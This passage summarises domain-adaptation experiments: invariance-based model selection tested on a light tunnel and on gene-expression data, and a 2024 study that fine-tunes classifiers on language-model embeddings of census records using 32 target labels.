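The first test on real data used the light tunnel, the device with a coloured lamp and polarising filters, to predict one sensor reading from other variables. Each of the three source domains had 10,000 measurements, and the target was a new experimental setting. The candidates came from tests of invariance across the sources. The pooled source model had the highest target error, followed by two methods that did not use target data. The new method had a low error with few labels and did better than simple selection as the number of labels grew.

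In a second test in the tunnel, 21 candidate models built on CLIP features predicted the lamp's brightness from images. Simple selection did worse than the model trained only on target labels, even though that model was among its options. The new method avoided this problem, moving from the best source-trained candidate towards the target-trained model as the number of target labels grew.

The third test predicted the activity of one gene from nine others. The sources were normal cells and cells in which researchers had suppressed one of three genes. The target sample ranged from 5 to 60 labelled cells. No set of features passed the invariance test, so all 512 subsets became candidates, which shows how little causal knowledge may be available in practice. The researchers excluded the experiment that suppressed the predicted gene, which would have directly changed the label mechanism. In all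 three tests they chose the method's cut-offs by a rule of thumb that does not satisfy the theorem's requirements, so the results support the general approach more than the exact guarantee.

### Language-model embeddings and 32 labels

In a larger experiment, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined whether better features reduce the number of target labels a model needs. It used the three American Community Survey tasks, with each of 51 regions serving as the source for each of the other 50, for a total of 2,550 source-target pairs per task and 7,650 overall.

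They wrote each person's record as text of the form "The [feature name] is [value]", added a description of the task, and used a language model to convert the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. They trained a small neural network on the source to predict the label from the embedding, then continued training it on 32 labelled examples from the target. They used another 32 target labels to choose the settings, so the method needs 64 target labels in all.

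The methods were compared by counting the pairs on which each one beat all the others by more than one percentage point.

| Task | Embeddings, no further training on the target | Embeddings, further training on 32 target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Moving house | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

The models in the first column also used 32 target labels to choose settings, so that column does not test domain generalisation. The percentages show how often the method won but not by how much. For public insurance, further training on the target raised performance by an average of 1.2 percentage points across all 2,550 pairs, and by 5.4 points on the 500 pairs with the strongest changes in P(Y|X). So the gain was small for most pairs, and the labels were most useful where theory predicts that source training does worst.

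An embedding is a fixed function of the record, so it cannot contain information about a person that the record lacks. If identical records have different labels in two states, so do their embeddings. Embeddings likely help because the language model's general knowledge makes the new relation easier to learn from a few examples.

A description of the target state can add information that the record does not contain. Zeng and colleagues tested this by attaching an embedding of Wikipedia's account of each state's economy. With further training on the target, the embedding improved the F1 score for public insurance by an average of 1.4 points across all pairs and 1.7 points on the hardest 500. Each network had trained on a single state and therefore seen only one description, which gave it little chance to learn how differences between economies affect the label.

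They also tested how best to use 64 target labels. On two of the three tasks, moving house and public insurance, using half for further training and half for choosing settings worked better than using all 64 for choosing settings. The technique for further training mattered little, since every version they tried clearly outperformed the network without further training.
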